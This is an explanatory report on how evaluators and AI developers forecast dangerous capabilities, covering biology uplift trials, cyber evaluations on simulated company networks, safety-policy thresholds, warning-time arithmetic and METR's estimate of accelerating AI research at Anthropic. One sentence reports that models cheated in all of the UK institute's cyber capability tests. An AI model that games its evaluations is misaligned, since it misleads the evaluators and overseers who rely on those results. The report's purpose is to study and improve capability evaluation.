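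The trial was in some ways easier than reality, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, so more practiced users might have gained more.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available in the seventh week. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors in analyzing genetic sequences, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, most forecasters who saw the result slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold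 uplift, the chance of an outbreak would be about twice as high.

### The same models on a screen

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison without a laboratory, using models from the same period. They gave 57 people with little experience of biology eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, some with a limit of 13 hours. People with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

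The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Some of the users' difficulty therefore came from getting good answers out of the model or recognizing them, rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. The virology test does not test either skill, because the evaluator gives the model a well-written question and scores the reply.

Participants in the study knew which group they were in, only ten people did the written problem sets, and a few found some of the questions online. But the gap between a fourfold gain on on-screen tasks and a gain of perhaps 1.4 times in laboratory work is large enough that these flaws probably do not explain all of it.

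### Where tacit knowledge was a barrier

Biosecurity experts have long considered tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, a barrier to misuse. On this view, written instructions alone do not make someone competent in a laboratory, because researchers learn much of the skill from one another in person. Economists used the same idea to explain which jobs computers could not do.

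SecureBio wrote its test to cover knowledge that virologists pick up from laboratory meetings and conversations rather than textbooks. Models did very well on it. Either this knowledge is easier to write down than virologists thought, or models pieced it together from fragments in papers, forums and patents. In both cases, a language model may be able to learn from text what virologists learn in person.

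The trial results are more mixed. Participants with and without access to language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Between weeks two and eight, those with access came to think the models were helping them less, while those without it increasingly believed a model would have helped.

But the pattern across tasks does not fit the idea. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the people with only the internet succeeded. Models also seemed to help most on this task, with 68.8% of the people who had them succeeding. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% with only the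 internet.

A task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and chemicals went much worse than expected. Choosing them depends largely on explicit information, but the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The comparison between tasks is rough, because participants chose what to work on and had to finish some tasks before starting others. Even so, anyone who had ranked the work by how much tacit knowledge it required would have wrongly expected AI to pass the virology test late and beginners to struggle most with growing cells.

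Hands-on work was hard for these beginners, as it is for robots. The trial suggests that the difficulty came partly from skills that nobody can put into words, but also from having to get many different things right over several weeks, including some that the model got wrong. Some of those obstacles will shrink as models improve, so a safeguard that relies on tacit knowledge may weaken even if robots don't improve.

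### How long the fastest team took

Hacking takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI can do the work itself rather than guiding a person through it. Evaluators often test this ability with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text.

Cybench, one of the tests in AI Digest's survey, consists of 40 such tasks from professional competitions. Its creators at Stanford University measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it had taken, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The competitions had already recorded these times, so the creators, unlike METR's researchers, did not have to pay anyone to do the tasks.

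The fastest team's time differs from the time a typical expert needs. If many teams attempt a task, at least one is likely to see the trick quickly. But a task will look harder than it is if teams leave it until the second day because it is worth few points.

Cybench's difficulty scale, based on how long the fastest team took to solve each task, initially matched model performance well. When the benchmark came out in 2024, models working without hints solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. By the end of 2025, the best overall score had reached 82%, so models must have been solving tasks far above the 11-minute mark. The scale roughly predicted the order in which models would solve tasks, but not how quickly they would improve.

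### The UK institute's ladder

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has built a difficulty scale with more levels. It sorts capture-the-flag tasks into four levels named after the kind of person who could do them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Simulated company networks, which the institute calls cyber ranges, sit above these four levels and require a model to plan an attack and carry out many steps in sequence.

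AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The results on the higher rungs followed within eight months:

| Rung | What it involves | First reported success |
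|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a weakly defended company network, about 20 hours' work for a person | April 2026: Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control equipment | May 2026: a newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no deliberate way in | December 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

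OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. It did so within weeks of the first, which came from a different company.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Models solved it the first time the institute used it, though the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

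The institute had planted weaknesses in its earlier networks for models to find. Here the models had to find their own way in. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its networks before. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy was less like a real company than its defenses suggest. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they still had no passwords. The next version will have separate tests for breaking in from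 outside and spreading once inside.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that its results do not show what members of the public could do with the models, because the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off.

An active defender may be the biggest omission. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on separate skills:

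| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion hardly improved, while the other two skills reached the top of the scale. A model has little need for evasion in a network with no security team. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the UK institute's result, because "hardened" can mean different things and the institute's models began with extra access. However, the hardest level on one difficulty scale may be only a middle level on another.

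Reaching a capability level does not lead directly to harm either. Skeptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. Harm also depends on safeguards and on whether attackers choose to use a model, just as companies' use of AI for a job depends on price and law.

### Whether models climbed the rungs in order

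Models mastered the institute's tasks in the expected order, from beginner tasks to expert tasks, then from The Last Ones to Zero Energy. This order is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because the institute built its harder networks after a model had completed The Last Ones, so no model could have beaten Zero Energy first. Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones while still failing about a quarter of the expert-level tasks, so the difficulty levels overlap.

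The order in which AI completed the two older networks is a better test, since both existed before any model had completed either. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones about a month before Cooling Tower. A forecaster relying on Cooling Tower's description would have predicted this order by assuming that industrial equipment is harder for AI to attack than office computers. The order does not support that assumption, because in April the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial part.

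Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the older networks and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model that fails at one difficulty level with a small token limit may succeed with a larger one. Cheating is a further complication. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July 2026 its staff found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

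### How much warning each rung gave

The institute counted the steps each model completed in The Last Ones as well as complete attacks. The step counts gave the clearest warning, because they showed models getting closer before any had completed the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

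Success on The Last Ones, if it counts as a warning, came about a month before a model completed Cooling Tower. That model was a later version of Mythos Preview, which had failed Cooling Tower in April. A developer that tests each model only once, before release, could miss such an improvement.

Zero Energy gave almost no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and the next model tested, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Mertens and colleagues called this kind of jump a crashing wave. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the true change may have been less abrupt. The institute had published another test of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, about two months before it announced the Zero Energy results, so the model could probably break into such a network for some weeks before the public learned of it. Similarly, Gemini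 1.5 Pro could outperform the typical virologist for over a year before SecureBio published its test.

The AI Security Institute has also tried to forecast progress by extending a trend. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, as METR does for software. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

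Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 8 hours would have taken about five doublings, or nearly two years. But less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, the institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Other models may have been better than Sonnet 4.5 at hacking in 2025, which would make the jump somewhat smaller.

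Mythos Preview was also too capable for the tasks to measure its limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and six long tasks are too few to show where such a model starts to fail. The institute had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It kept the token limit for these tests low, at 2.5 million, partly because without a limit models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a task length. According to Thesis9, it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

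The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, also gives defenders some warning. In a summary from the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model reaches a new level of difficulty, defenders may therefore have about half a year before people can use a similar ability without restrictions. This estimate doesn't depend on a theory of which tasks are hard, but the Institute warned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

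## Safety thresholds written as task descriptions

AI developers' own safety policies also rank dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in such a policy, that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and has two levels for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could create new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar thresholds, paraphrased here:

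| Policy | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or produces a threat without human help | Breaks into many hardened critical systems without human help | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
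| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: significantly helps people with, say, a science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces a world-leading specialist on a team making a new one | None | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |

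The biological thresholds mostly describe uplift, or how much a model could help someone, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model could do itself. For AI research, the developers describe either the people a model could replace or how fast the company would advance.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives, as an example of a baseline, a world whose best AI is from 2023. A fixed year keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better AI.

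Much of the wording still takes judgment to apply, since the policies don't define how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which is weaker than showing that a model has it.

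The consequences of reaching a threshold also vary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls, while High capability in biology or cyber also triggers protections against misuse. The April 2025 framework did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

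### The assumption behind a warning task

Evaluators can't ask a beginner to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, so they give models easier or safer tasks, such as a written virology test, and treat success as a warning. If a model fails, they infer that the dangerous capability is still some way off. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep lighter safeguards on a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

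This reasoning includes two predictions, that models will master the warning task before the dangerous one and that the gap will be long enough to prepare. Google DeepMind made both explicit in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. The company planned "early warning evaluations" to flag any model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the gap between the warning task and the dangerous capability in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company would test models at every fourfold increase and aim for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model became able to do the warning task just after a test, the next test would come after a fourfold increase, leaving the company only a further 1.5-fold increase in which to act before the model reached the dangerous capability.

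In its current policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth in effective compute in a year as an example of a normal pace. At that rate, a 1.5-fold increase takes ln(1.5)/ln(9) of a year, or about 2.2 months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the same increase takes about 1.1 months.

The sixfold buffer was also a guess. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions."

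### How the warning time shrinks

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer could use the lower level as a warning of the higher one.

Suppose the developer assumes that the two are 12 months apart, tests every six months and needs four months to prepare safeguards. A model might pass the lower level just after a test, so the developer may not notice for six months. The shortest possible warning is therefore

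shortest warning = gap / speed of progress − testing interval.

Here a speed of 1 is the pace that the developer assumed. If the model is equally likely to pass the lower level at any time between tests, the results are:

| Case | Gap (months) | Warning (months) | Chance of at least four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 12 | 6 to 12 | 100% |
| Progress doubles in speed | 6 | 0 to 6 | 33% |
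| Progress doubles, tests every three months | 6 | 3 to 6 | 67% |
| Dangerous capability comes three months first | −3 | None: the alert is 3 to 9 months late | 0% |

If AI progress doubles in speed, the time between capabilities halves, but the guaranteed warning disappears because the testing interval stays the same. Testing more often restores some of that warning. If the capabilities arrive in a different order than predicted, more frequent tests only make the alert less late.

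AI research is an especially hard case because a model that can do some of a company's research shortens the time until the next model can do more. Estimates of that time based on past progress are then too long, and the error grows as models get closer to the dangerous capability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusual access to Anthropic, where this may be happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there between mid-August and late October 2026, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

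They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
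| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. They report METR's main caveat as well, that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade.

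Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

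The result surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt had also been surprised by AI's strength on checkable software tasks. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone can be read as a single jump with no lasting acceleration. Scores from Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading, but outsiders had not had access to those scores.

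Doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in research work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, then

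pace of discovery = √(labor × experimental compute).

With experimental compute fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times as much because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about 12. The similarity between the two figures is weak support for her estimate, since the formula is very simple and people are poor judges of their own speed.

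### A threshold met on expectations

Under Anthropic's current policy, the doubling threshold is met if the company would "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would see without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. Anthropic's position changed over nine months:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate entry-level research, though this is getting harder to rule out |
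| August | AI has made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | The company has met it |

The public August statement was firmer than the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

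The November 10 statement appeared in a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing it on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on the observed performance of the models it already had. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the previous day's statement, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

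Counting expected progress lets a company act before the danger arrives. It also makes the threshold depend on the company's own forecast, which outsiders cannot check without the redacted evidence. Even with that evidence, a best estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would not show whether progress had doubled. Based on METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

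The decision may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced the crossing.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. Development does not automatically stop, but Anthropic promises to delay it as needed to contain catastrophic risk if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

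The case also casts doubt on the assumed order. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November METR estimated that progress had doubled, though it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. A developer waiting for full automation of that work would have had no warning of the acceleration. It is unknown whether entry-level automation came first, because the current policy no longer has a separate threshold for it.

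### Choosing experiments

Some forecasters expected AI to remain worse than people at choosing experiments after it had overtaken them at coding. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project imagined AI systems surpassing the best human coders in March 2027 while their developer kept its human engineers, partly because "research taste" was hard to train with slow feedback and little data. *TastyBench* quotes the project as expecting that, without better choice of experiments, limits on hardware and waiting time would cause sharply diminishing returns.

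Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so coding ability did not affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard.

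The score is the experimental compute the expert used divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The best score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

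*AI 2027* may still have had the order right, since AI was already writing most of the leading labs' code. But models passed this expert standard five months before a date when the scenario still had them below it. The trend is less clear, because when Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead of the compute they took, the best models were still doubling only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

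The test also gives the model a problem to work on, and models do worse at judging which problems are worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

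"Research taste" is therefore too broad a description to serve as a warning task. By late 2026, models had passed one reasonable test of it and failed two others. They did best where experiments produced a score, as they have in mathematics and software.

### Ways to get more warning

With a wide enough safety margin, a developer can absorb forecasting mistakes and doesn't need to predict exactly when a dangerous capability will arrive. A developer that tests every six months and wants at least six months of warning needs a warning task that models master 12 months before the dangerous capability, at the assumed pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast, the same guarantee requires a task that models would have mastered 24 months ahead at the assumed pace. Such an early warning would put costly safeguards on many harmless models. The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure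 the margin, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer.

**Using several different warning tasks** protects against relying on a bad one. Predictions from task descriptions put about 60% of task pairs in the right order on unfamiliar benchmarks. If each of five warning tasks had an independent 60% chance of being solved before the dangerous capability appeared, at least one would be solved in time 99% of the time. But responding to the first success would cause many false alarms, and waiting for three would give timely warning in only 68% of cases. Real tasks are also not independent, since one change in training can affect them all. To examine how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments.

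**Tracking trends** can reveal an acceleration before any model passes a warning task. It suits AI research well because Anthropic's threshold is a rate of progress. But it is hard to choose what to track. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and TasteVal gave doubling times of 3 or 14.6 months for the same skill. For biology, a trend in test scores also doesn't show which score would mean a beginner could do harm.

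Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the biological thresholds describe. The 2025 laboratory trial revealed an error in the forecasts that a written test could not have, but a newer model came out before the trial ended. Trials are even harder to run in AI research, where a company would have to withhold AI from some of its staff. Surveys are easier to run, but METR found that Anthropic's February survey of its staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

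More frequent testing shortens the time that a new ability can go unnoticed. Anthropic tried three-month intervals under its first policy, finished one round three days late, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and such tests can miss an ability however often the company runs them. Testing after a set amount of progress, as the fourfold rule required, would make tests more frequent as progress sped up, but it requires a dependable measure of progress.

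**Preparing without a forecast** means adopting protections without predicting the order in which AI will gain capabilities. Narayanan prefers adapting to AI's abilities over predicting them, and some protections are useful whenever the danger comes. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen customers and orders now. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. The objection is that legitimate biologists face delays and refusals even if the danger is years away. Choosing which harms to prepare for also requires some view of what AI will be able to do.

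Anthropic's closest equivalent for AI research is a plan to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior. The logs would be useful whether acceleration came early or late, but they would not slow it.
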